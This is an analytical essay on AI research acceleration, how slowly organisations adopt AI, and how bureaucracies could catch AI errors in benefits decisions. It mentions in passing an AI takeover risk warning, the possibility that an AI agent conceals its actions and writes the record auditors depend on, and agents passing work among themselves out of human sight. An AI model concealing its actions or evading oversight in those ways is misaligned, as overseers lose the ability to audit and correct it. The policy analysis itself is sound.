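So both measurements could be correct, with AI completing nine-hour tasks on a benchmark but failing a fifth of 16-minute tasks in an office. A 33-fold gap would not by itself give institutions much time. Closing it would take about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is less than two years at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. Naam accepts this arithmetic in principle. His stronger objection is that the length of tasks AI can handle in real work is hardly catching up. Between June and October, the task length that OpenAI's agents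 completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

That finding depends on the choice of 80 percent. In the table, the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time grew by less than a third between March and October, but the length at which they succeed half the time grew 2.6-fold. The benchmark rule, applied to OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year, would predict growth of about 3.8-fold over those seven months. By the 50 percent measure, then, agents' performance on real work improved, but more slowly than the benchmark trend. Each month's curve rests on only two data points, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But the pattern is clear enough in OpenAI's own figures, where success on the longest tasks nearly tripled.

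How reliable AI needs to be depends on the job. A researcher can run several attempts and keep the one that works, so AI that succeeds half the time may save a lot of effort when checking is quick. A hospital could not let AI prescribe drugs unsupervised even if it were right 80 percent of the time. The same model could therefore speed up an AI company considerably while still being too unreliable to treat patients on its own.

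This is also why Naam's figures and METR's doubling are compatible. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve with people and AI working together, and AI can help with that long before it can work alone for days. But extrapolating Anthropic's index suggests that assistance will soon turn into automation, while extrapolating the 80 percent line suggests that people will remain necessary for years.

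For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also favored their own output over better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to improve itself.

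Epoch's results are a particular problem for anyone who relies on a single index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but Fable averaged 82 percent on the real tasks and Astra 65 percent. If models with similar scores can differ this much at real work, the growth of such a score could double while what AI can do for an organisation changes by more or less than that. However, Epoch tested only its own kind of work, and it judged the models by the standard expected of an employee, which is a high bar. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

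### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's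 report understated the acceleration.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted METR report, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not claim to have observed the required speed-up in current models.

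If the speed of progress nearly doubles and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Whether observing this would meet the threshold depends on how much of the doubling must come from AI, which the wording leaves open.

Less than three months after saying "not yet", Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from stronger models and how much from better measurement, because Anthropic redacted the evidence. Either way, a regulator who relied on the August report would have had very little warning.

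### How forecasts moved in 2026

METR's findings surprised many people who follow AI closely, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz had already changed his mind, and the findings shifted his views only slightly.

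According to a comment thread on Second Thoughts, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had earlier judged that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in its scenario. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz notes that research doubled in speed several months earlier than in *AI 2027*. The scenario was therefore too slow on the speed-up of research, one of its central quantities, even though Naam finds that it overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

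Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly came to a similar view in May. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a 60 percent or more chance that AI could build its own successor without any human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher that works under human supervision is March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it had already built an automated "research intern" that could handle some tasks lasting a few days, but it expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

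Cotra makes the most dramatic extrapolation. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple version of the reasoning starts from the last year, in which Anthropic made two years' worth of progress and ended at double its old pace. If another two years' worth doubles the pace again, that will take about nine months, and the next doubling about four. But one observed doubling cannot show whether a second will follow. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, each further two years' worth will take a full year, and progress will be rapid but not explosive.

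Christiano's change matters more for the gradual case because he supplied much of the argument for it. His warning of meaningful takeover risk within six to twelve months is compatible with premise 1 but hard to reconcile with premise 2.

Patel shortened his timeline largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. OpenAI's and Epoch's evidence that AI still struggles with planning and judgement is a reason not to extrapolate from mathematics to all of AI research.

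Erdil remains much more cautious, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Some of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different events. A single company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, long before machines did every job in the economy. But Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate, at least on what is easy to count. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and forecasters with strong general records underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.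 Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Forecasters with strong records thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. That is still about 0.1% of world output. If Christiano's present dates are right, AI could become capable of taking over while its sales are hundreds of times smaller than the tens of trillions of dollars a year that he associated with a slow takeoff.

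## How fast organisations take up AI

Premise 3 of the gradual case is that organisations will widely adopt weaker AI before much stronger AI exists. A hospital has to use AI to learn from it, and it learns little if the AI only types up doctors' notes. By late 2026 many American workers had used AI in their jobs, but far fewer employers had reorganised any work around it.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

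In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, innovation and diffusion each have their own speed limit. Narayanan lists the limits in his slides on the essay. Invention slows when researchers crowd around the same few ideas. Innovation slows because a model that usually gives the right answer is still far from being a product people can rely on. Diffusion slows first because individuals have to learn how to use the product, and then because organisations have to change their structures and sometimes need new laws.

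Organisations are slowest to adopt AI for high-stakes uses, because complex models can fail in conditions that nobody thought to test. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes the essay's example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital software, found the tool accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers had to try each improvement on real roads to get the data for the next one.

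The essay also argues that adoption is shallow even where little is at stake. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The same study found that personal computers spread more slowly, reaching 20 percent of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while chatbots are cheap or free, and that AI may well have spread more slowly than computers when measured by hours of use.

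Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A company deploys a feature by making it available, which it can do for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels faster than earlier technologies, which they attribute to new features reaching everyone at once. People who got the internet in the 1990s had usually waited years for prices to fall and had practised at work or at a friend's house. With AI, everyone has to keep deciding whether to use each new feature, and mostly they decide not to.

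In June 2026 they applied the argument to programmers, who have adopted AI faster than almost anyone and face few regulations. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI now writes most of the code. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan estimates that each part is roughly a third of the work and says that programmers now spend the time AI saves on deciding and delivering.

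If AI made writing code instantaneous and nothing else changed, an engineer who spends a third of their time on it would get through 1.5 times as much work. The studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, so they could get through at most 1.1 to 2.6 times as much. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of 12 times. Either they are severely overestimating it, or AI at Anthropic has also begun to take over some of the deciding and checking.

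Employment figures fit the cautious view so far. The number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but Federal Reserve economists estimate that it is growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had done so because of AI they had already put to use. Some companies are therefore losing experienced people before they have learned from gradual use whether AI can replace them.

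Yascha Mounk, who conducted the interview, objected that companies founded around AI could organise themselves quite differently and need much less human judgement. Narayanan agreed that this is a central disagreement with his critics. Existing firms provide little evidence on this question, because a new competitor doesn't have to persuade anyone to give up an old procedure.

### What factories did with electric motors

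Electrification is the standard example of slow diffusion. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft, the belts and the layout of the machines, so the work went on much as before.

The larger gain came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done instead of lining them up along a shaft, build lighter, single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. You On AI's *The Electric Motor Transition*, which draws on the economic historian Warren Devine's research, identifies this change in layout as the critical step.

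*new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, by Buteau, summarises the economic historian Paul David's measurements of how long American factories took to adopt electric power. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power. The share reached half about forty years after the electrical age began. Between 1919 and 1929, growth in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, sped up by five percentage points. Five extra points a year for ten years would mean about 60 percent more output from the same workers and equipment. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong puts the time from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s to the reorganisation of factories at nearly half a century, and sees the same pattern in computers.

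A hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the drive shaft. Reorganising might mean letting AI take the patient's history before the appointment, having nurses handle the cases it marks as routine, and rewriting the rules on who is liable for a missed diagnosis.

The timing of adoption is less certain than the mechanism. AI would reach the halfway mark in the early 2060s if it followed David's forty-year schedule from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But AI already accounted for up to 3.5 percent of working hours less than two years after that release, while motors took nearly twenty years to approach 5 percent of factory power. The two shares measure different things, and much of the early AI use was trivial, but the comparison suggests a faster start. Economies may also have become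 quicker at adopting new technologies. An article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2025) describes the productivity gains from information technology as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effect of steam.

### Why AI could spread faster

To adopt electricity, factory owners had to buy motors and wire their buildings, and many had to wait for a power station. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that AI needed much less preparation. Most office work had long been done on computers, and chip factories could easily switch to making chips for AI. An employer can now get AI through an update to software its staff already use.

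Suppliers can also change how people use AI without requiring them to learn anything. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models when they had to select them from a menu. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their guide that use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began selecting a model automatically. This is some evidence against their argument, because the menu's poor design caused part of what looked like slow human learning.

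A more far-reaching argument is that AI can do some of the adapting itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, the idea that very capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, AI can already draft a new procedure, write the code that connects two databases and answer a nurse's questions about both.

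How much time this saves depends on which steps cause the delay. Suppose a hospital needs three years to adopt a system, one for software and training and two for regulatory approval, insurance and negotiations with staff. If AI did all the software and training instantly, adoption would still take two years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to be of the second kind. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that a start-up or a lightly regulated country might get round such obstacles, as Uber did with taxi laws, by adopting AI early and out-competing those who follow the rules.

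Noah Smith, who doubts that slowing AI down would help, thinks diffusion looks slow only from a distance. In Noahpinion, he argues that a technology does little for a given use until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and that its contribution to productivity in that use then grows very fast and soon levels off. He cites Fiszbein and colleagues (2024) on electrification and Bartel (2005) on computer-controlled machines, and describes the result as a lot of small local singularities.

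Smith's account is compatible with David's forty years. If textile mills, steelworks and bakeries each changed over within a few years, but at different times, the national figures would still rise slowly over decades. In *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They could be right about a single threshold for the whole economy even if Smith is right about thousands of small ones. But the local threshold is the one that matters to a hospital, and its managers get no practice from the years of slow national growth before it.

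### How many organisations have changed their work

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the main official survey of American firms every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Earlier figures are much lower, partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used in producing goods or services, whereas it now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

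Other surveys measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares firms' answers with those of individual workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by number of employees. *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories* reports whether employees think their organisation has integrated AI. TechInformed gives a later figure for firms, from a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis study. The economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, gave the Chinese business outlet Yicai a rough estimate of how many firms know how to profit from AI (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, 2026).

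| What the figure counts | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
| Employees who say their organisation has integrated AI | late 2025 | 38% | *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories* |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms using AI | second quarter of 2026 | just over 21% | TechInformed |
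| Firms that have worked out how to gain from AI | July 2026 | perhaps 10% | Furman, in Yicai |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | Second Thoughts |

The share rises when the survey weights firms by employment because large firms use AI more. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows that by August 2026 about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using it. Even so, more workers use AI (41 percent) than work at firms that report using it (32 percent). Some of them are presumably like the doctor who consults a chatbot privately, which gives the hospital no rules, records or experience. The number of these private users could be higher than the gap between the two figures suggests, since many people at firms that use AI don't use it themselves.

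Growth in AI use among firms also seems to have slowed. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, as measured by the survey's old question. Under the new question, the share rose from 18 percent at the end of 2025 to just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is an increase of about a sixth in roughly half a year, compared with nearly a third at the earlier pace. The change of question makes the comparison imperfect, but the survey shows nothing like the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

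Furman's estimate of 10 percent comes closest to measuring reorganisation, though it is only an informed guess. He divides firms into three groups. Most have not applied AI on any real scale. Others have hired people to explore it and are less productive for now, because they pay for more hours without producing more. Perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and gained a great deal. He expects the struggling firms to join the successful ones eventually, a dip and recovery that economists call a J-curve. The struggling firms resemble factories that paid for motors before changing their layout.

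### Productivity and revenue

If a tenth of firms have learned to profit from AI, the effect on national productivity should be small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". In July he had told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes older than generative AI.

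Headline growth figures can mislead in either direction. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) reports that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder, grew only 0.2 percent over the year. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, productivity grew by about 3 percent a year.

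Spending on data centres also makes it harder to infer AI uptake from GDP, because it can raise GDP without any hospital or law firm using AI. Furman estimates that the construction boom has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of higher share prices. The first figure is small because the country imports most of the equipment.

The effect is small partly because people use AI for few of their working hours. The study of working hours in 2024 estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This estimate in effect assumes that people are a quarter more productive during the hours they use AI. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 percent of all working hours to raise national productivity by 10 percent.

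The gain per hour may stay modest partly because people have to check AI's work. According to Social Europe's article, spreadsheets and search engines saved time outright, while AI produces plausible work that an expert still has to verify. In 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that AI had invented, and the opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did.

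AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than productivity. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But revenue can come from a few very heavy users. At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost about $600,000 over a working year. About 170,000 people using AI that heavily would generate the entire $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July. This revenue shows that some customers find AI extremely valuable, but it is weak evidence that institutions in general are learning to use it.

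### Models that outsiders cannot use

Premise 3 also requires that organisations have access to the AI that comes just before the most powerful kind. The companies that build the strongest models use them first. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff were already working with models the company had not released. A hospital cannot find out how such a model behaves on a ward until the company offers it to customers.

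A delay of a few months between building a model and releasing it matters more as progress speeds up. With a four-month delay, a company's best internal model is about a quarter more capable than the one it sells if capability doubles every year, but nearly five times as capable if capability grows a hundredfold every year.

AI companies have good reasons to release models, mainly revenue, but they also have reasons to wait. Safety testing takes time, a release shows competitors what is possible, and chips that serve customers can't be used for research. The last reason becomes stronger as AI gets better at research, because a company might gain more from having a model work on its successor than from selling access to it.

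AI companies are reorganising their own work around AI agents more thoroughly than anyone else. Premise 3 is therefore closest to true for the companies whose speed worries its critics. Their experience of managing research agents may do little to help a court decide whether to accept AI-written evidence.

### How slow adoption could make change more abrupt

When AI improves faster than organisations can absorb it, a backlog of useful but unused capabilities builds up. Furman told Yicai that firms use only a fraction of what existing models can do. Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in February 2026, saying that AI's economic impact could be much greater than it is even if the technology stopped improving.

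Under Smith's local thresholds, organisations have to reorganise more jobs at once when AI progresses faster. Suppose AI's capability has to double ten times to go from being good enough for the easiest jobs to being good enough for the hardest, with the other jobs evenly spaced between them. Suppose also that organisations take two years to reorganise a job once AI can do it. If capability doubles once a year, organisations are reorganising about a fifth of all jobs at any time. If it doubles four times a year, AI becomes good enough for every job within two and a half years, and at the peak organisations are reorganising four-fifths of all jobs at once.

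Slower adoption would spread out the disruption, but institutions would no longer learn from reorganising around weaker AI before the strongest arrived. If reorganising a job took ten years instead of two, and capability doubled four times a year, the first organisations would finish seven and a half years after AI had become good enough for everything.

A backlog of unused AI capabilities is less worrying if the obstacles to using them disappear one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to expect this, because changing malpractice law doesn't make AI easier to use in air traffic control. But several obstacles could also disappear together. AI that learned each workplace's habits by itself would remove the same barrier everywhere, and a few successful AI-run firms could force a whole industry to follow within a year or two. With electrification, most of the gains from forty years of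 better motors and cheaper power arrived in the 1920s.

Narayanan argues in his slides that restricting access to AI makes shocks more sudden when they come, and he urges governments to promote diffusion by paying for training, digitising records and publishing data. This advice conflicts with treating slow diffusion as a safeguard, unless organisations can speed up their use of today's AI without also becoming quicker to hand over work to later models. But a hospital that had already connected its records to AI and taught its staff to rely on it could install a much stronger model in an afternoon.

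## What happens when AI enters a bureaucracy

A ministry that adopts AI already has ways of catching its staff's mistakes. Premise 4 of the gradual case depends on these checks catching AI's mistakes too, and on the ministry learning from those mistakes. Some checks would work well on AI, but others work mainly because officials are slow, handle a limited number of cases and can lose their jobs.

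### How a bureaucracy checks its own work

A bureaucracy handles large numbers of cases by dividing the work into roles, setting rules, keeping records and letting people challenge its decisions. In a benefits office, one official might check an applicant's documents, another calculate the payment and a third approve unusual cases. Written rules determine which income counts. The file shows who did what, and an applicant who disagrees with a decision can ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal.

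Dividing work into roles can limit AI just as it limits a new clerk. An office can let a model read payslips without letting it issue payments. But a second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Britain's Department for Transport uses AI to sort responses to public consultations, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. People approve the list of themes, and several language models then vote on which theme each response belongs to. If three models were each right 90 percent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 97 percent of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would still be right only 90 percent of the time. The tool was less accurate for some demographic groups, so the models may well share some weaknesses.

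Software can record its own steps more easily than an official can. British departments also publish records of the AI tools they use. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: Redbox*, for example, gives the purpose of an internal chatbot and the team responsible for it. But such a record doesn't explain why a claimant's payment fell. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that in California's food-benefit programme, the letter announcing a decision is often the only public justification for it. An AI that writes this letter after the decision can give a fluent reason that played no part in the decision.

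Appeals and audits are designed for the number of cases that people can process. An official who misreads a rule might get a few hundred cases wrong before a colleague notices. A model that misapplies the same rule could get the whole country's cases wrong within a day. But the model's error is easier to fix, because the office can correct one system instead of retraining 500 people. AI could therefore be safer or more dangerous than human officials, depending on how quickly somebody notices the error.

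The threat of discipline gives officials a reason to be careful, because one who ignores the rules may lose a promotion or a job. An office can stop using an AI model, but it can't count on the threat of removal to make the model careful. Responsibility for the model's mistakes then falls on the official who signed the decision, the manager who bought the system or the company that supplied it, and each can plausibly blame the others.

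### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that large models resemble markets and bureaucracies more than they resemble agents with goals of their own. They think most discussions of superintelligence understate the resemblance to bureaucracies. Markets, bureaucracies and large models all compress a complicated world into something people can use. A price does this for the supply of wheat, a census category for a population, and a language model for an enormous body of text.

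They call these simplified descriptions coarse-grainings, and stress that what a description leaves out can determine who gains from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders relied on a few broad grades of quality. Grain elevator owners mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain. The farmers felt somebody was stealing from them, but the system looked technical and they struggled to explain how the theft worked. A benefits claimant could have the same difficulty if a model gave too little weight to something unusual in her file.

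Farrell and Shalizi also reject the idea, which they attribute to Justin Bullock and colleagues, that AGI could replace most of a bureaucracy. Officials often have to choose between aims that nobody can measure on a single scale. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping unemployed people immediately. A very capable AI might predict each policy's results better than any official, but its predictions would not settle which results to prefer.

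Farrell and Shalizi's most practical argument is that AI may handle unusual cases badly. They cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observed that an official uses a new kind of case to refine her understanding of the policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training and may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Farrell and Shalizi expect the same of any statistical model, because training favours good average performance over rare cases. AI's recent mathematical proofs make this look too sweeping, though computers can check proofs but not whether an office has treated an unusual family fairly.

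Before ChatGPT existed, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) that all three are artificial intelligences because they reduce reality to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and then look for patterns. He notes that people at first found bureaucracies and markets alien too, and later regulated both after repeated failures.

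Danzig suggests supervising AI as an agency supervises junior officials. An agency keeps reassessing its officials through probation and audits, and gives them wider responsibilities only if they do well, whereas engineers usually test a machine and then accept it for use. Societies developed these controls on officials over centuries, and Danzig warns that they will have far less time to develop equivalents for AI. Frequent new models make such supervision harder, because an agency that needs a year to assess a model cannot finish if the supplier replaces it every six months.

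Both comparisons work better for AI that gives advice than for AI that acts. An office can now give an AI agent a goal and access to the office's computers, and let it look up records, send letters and assign parts of the work to other agents. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #1*, describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork taking a task back from an agent it had assigned and completing the work itself. He thinks we need new concepts for such relations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more specific objection that the usual models of human oversight assume a person receives the AI's output. When agents pass work to one another, people might not see it until after a payment, for example, has gone out.

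Bureaucracies already delegate work without watching every step, as ministers do to officials and officials do to contractors. An agency can treat an AI agent similarly, limiting what it may spend or change and requiring a person's approval for anything beyond those limits. The comparison is much less helpful if the AI conceals what it is doing, because auditors and tribunals depend on the written record, and the AI may have written most of it.

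### One benefits claim, four ways

Suppose a warehouse worker with irregular shifts applies for food benefits. One payslip includes a one-off holiday bonus, which state law excludes from regular income. The benefits office's AI counts it anyway, so her monthly income appears $300 higher than it is and her benefit is too low. Who can catch the error depends on how much of the work the office has given to AI.

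When AI drafts, it summarises the payslips and writes the letter, and a caseworker makes the decision. She can catch the mistake if she knows the rule about bonuses and opens the payslip instead of relying on the summary. She probably knows the rule, because she still calculates benefits herself. But the summary shows only a total, which gives her no reason to suspect a mistake.

**AI recommends.** The AI proposes an amount, and the caseworker approves or changes it. She needs the same knowledge as before, and enough confidence to overrule a system that is usually right. According to an official register, caseworkers have the final say when they use a decision-support tool called Avola. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", partly because caseworkers may see the software as simply applying the law.

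*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for many benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Those without AI got 49 percent right, compared with the 20 to 25 percent they could expect from guessing. Others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. When the chatbot was right at least 96 percent of the time, caseworkers got 76 percent right.

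Wrong suggestions from the chatbot hurt caseworkers even on the easiest questions, where they cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. When the chatbot was right 80 to 93 percent of the time, they scored 73 percent, so they would have done better by copying every answer. A manager could take this as a reason to remove the caseworkers. The office would then lose its only check on the remaining errors, and the caseworkers would lose the practice they need to recognise errors.

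Citations can make people less likely to reject wrong AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an experiment with 46 doctors, AI raised accuracy from 71 to 83 percent. Doctors resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time when no cited source seemed to support it, but only 35 percent when one did. In the warehouse worker's case, a recommendation that linked to a real rule on monthly income could be more misleading than one with no link.

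Reviewers also need enough time. If checking a recommendation properly takes five minutes, checking 1,000 a day requires about 12 full-time reviewers. If an office keeps only three to save money, they have about 75 seconds for each case.

An office can also reverse the order and have AI check a caseworker's decision for mistakes. From October 2027, American states will have to pay part of the cost of food benefits if their payment error rate is 6 percent or higher, which gives them a strong reason to check payments before they go out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used official records to simulate several ways of doing this. In the simulations, choosing cases for review with statistical risk scores alone was about seven times as expensive as combining the scores with AI that flags specific discrepancies.

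The saving comes largely from pointing a reviewer to the right page, but it depends on assumptions about AI that nobody has yet confirmed in a benefits office. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI flags 80 percent of the errors visible in a file and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors it flags, so about 64 percent of visible errors get fixed. The bonus would be a visible error. The AI would miss income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the documents would contain no trace of it.

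**When AI decides and claimants can appeal**, the claimant is the first person who can catch the error. To do so, she has to know that bonuses don't count, and the letter has to show that the AI counted hers. She also needs the time and confidence to appeal. Suppose the office makes 100,000 decisions and 5,000 are wrong, half of them in the claimant's favour. Nobody will appeal those 2,500. If one in ten of the people who lose money appeals, the tribunal sees 250 of the 5,000 errors, and a judge who handles them one by one may not notice that they have the same cause.

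Auditors could find the pattern if they knew where to look. If the AI wrongly refuses every foster carer, and foster carers make up one in 1,000 claimants, a random sample of 300 cases has a 74 percent chance of including none of them. An auditor who sampled foster carers specifically would find the problem immediately, but thinking to do that takes knowledge of benefits law and of the people who claim.

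Claimants could use AI to prepare their appeals, though the advice isn't yet reliable. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (February 2026) reports that the Open Data Institute asked chatbots more than 22,000 questions about British public services. Many answers were correct, but the chatbots rarely indicated that they lacked an answer. One gave the wrong conditions for an allowance for people raising a child whose parents have died. Better chatbots would create a different problem, because most of the 2,500 people who had lost money might then appeal to a tribunal with enough judges for 250 appeals.

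**AI designs the rules.** The AI turns the law into the program that decides claims, and the program mistakenly counts everything an employer pays in a month. Each decision follows the program, so a caseworker who checks a calculation against the program's rules will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the program with the law, or notice that people with irregular pay are losing out. That takes someone who can read both statutes and code, and preferably a statistician too.

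Georgetown University's Beeck Center found that language models were better at converting benefits policy into code when the policy was simple and the instructions detailed. The center recommends that people review the results. Even small programs can contain serious mistakes that are easy to miss. Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of Useful AI* imagines a rural town that uses AI to write a scheduler for rubbish collection and later discovers that the program sends residents' requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night.

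### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, failed because of a bad rule. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply further evidence, the system spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights.

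Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in each, including the 13 when she truthfully reported earning nothing. The government would demand repayment, and she would have to disprove the debt with payslips that might be several years old. Automation increased the number of these reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

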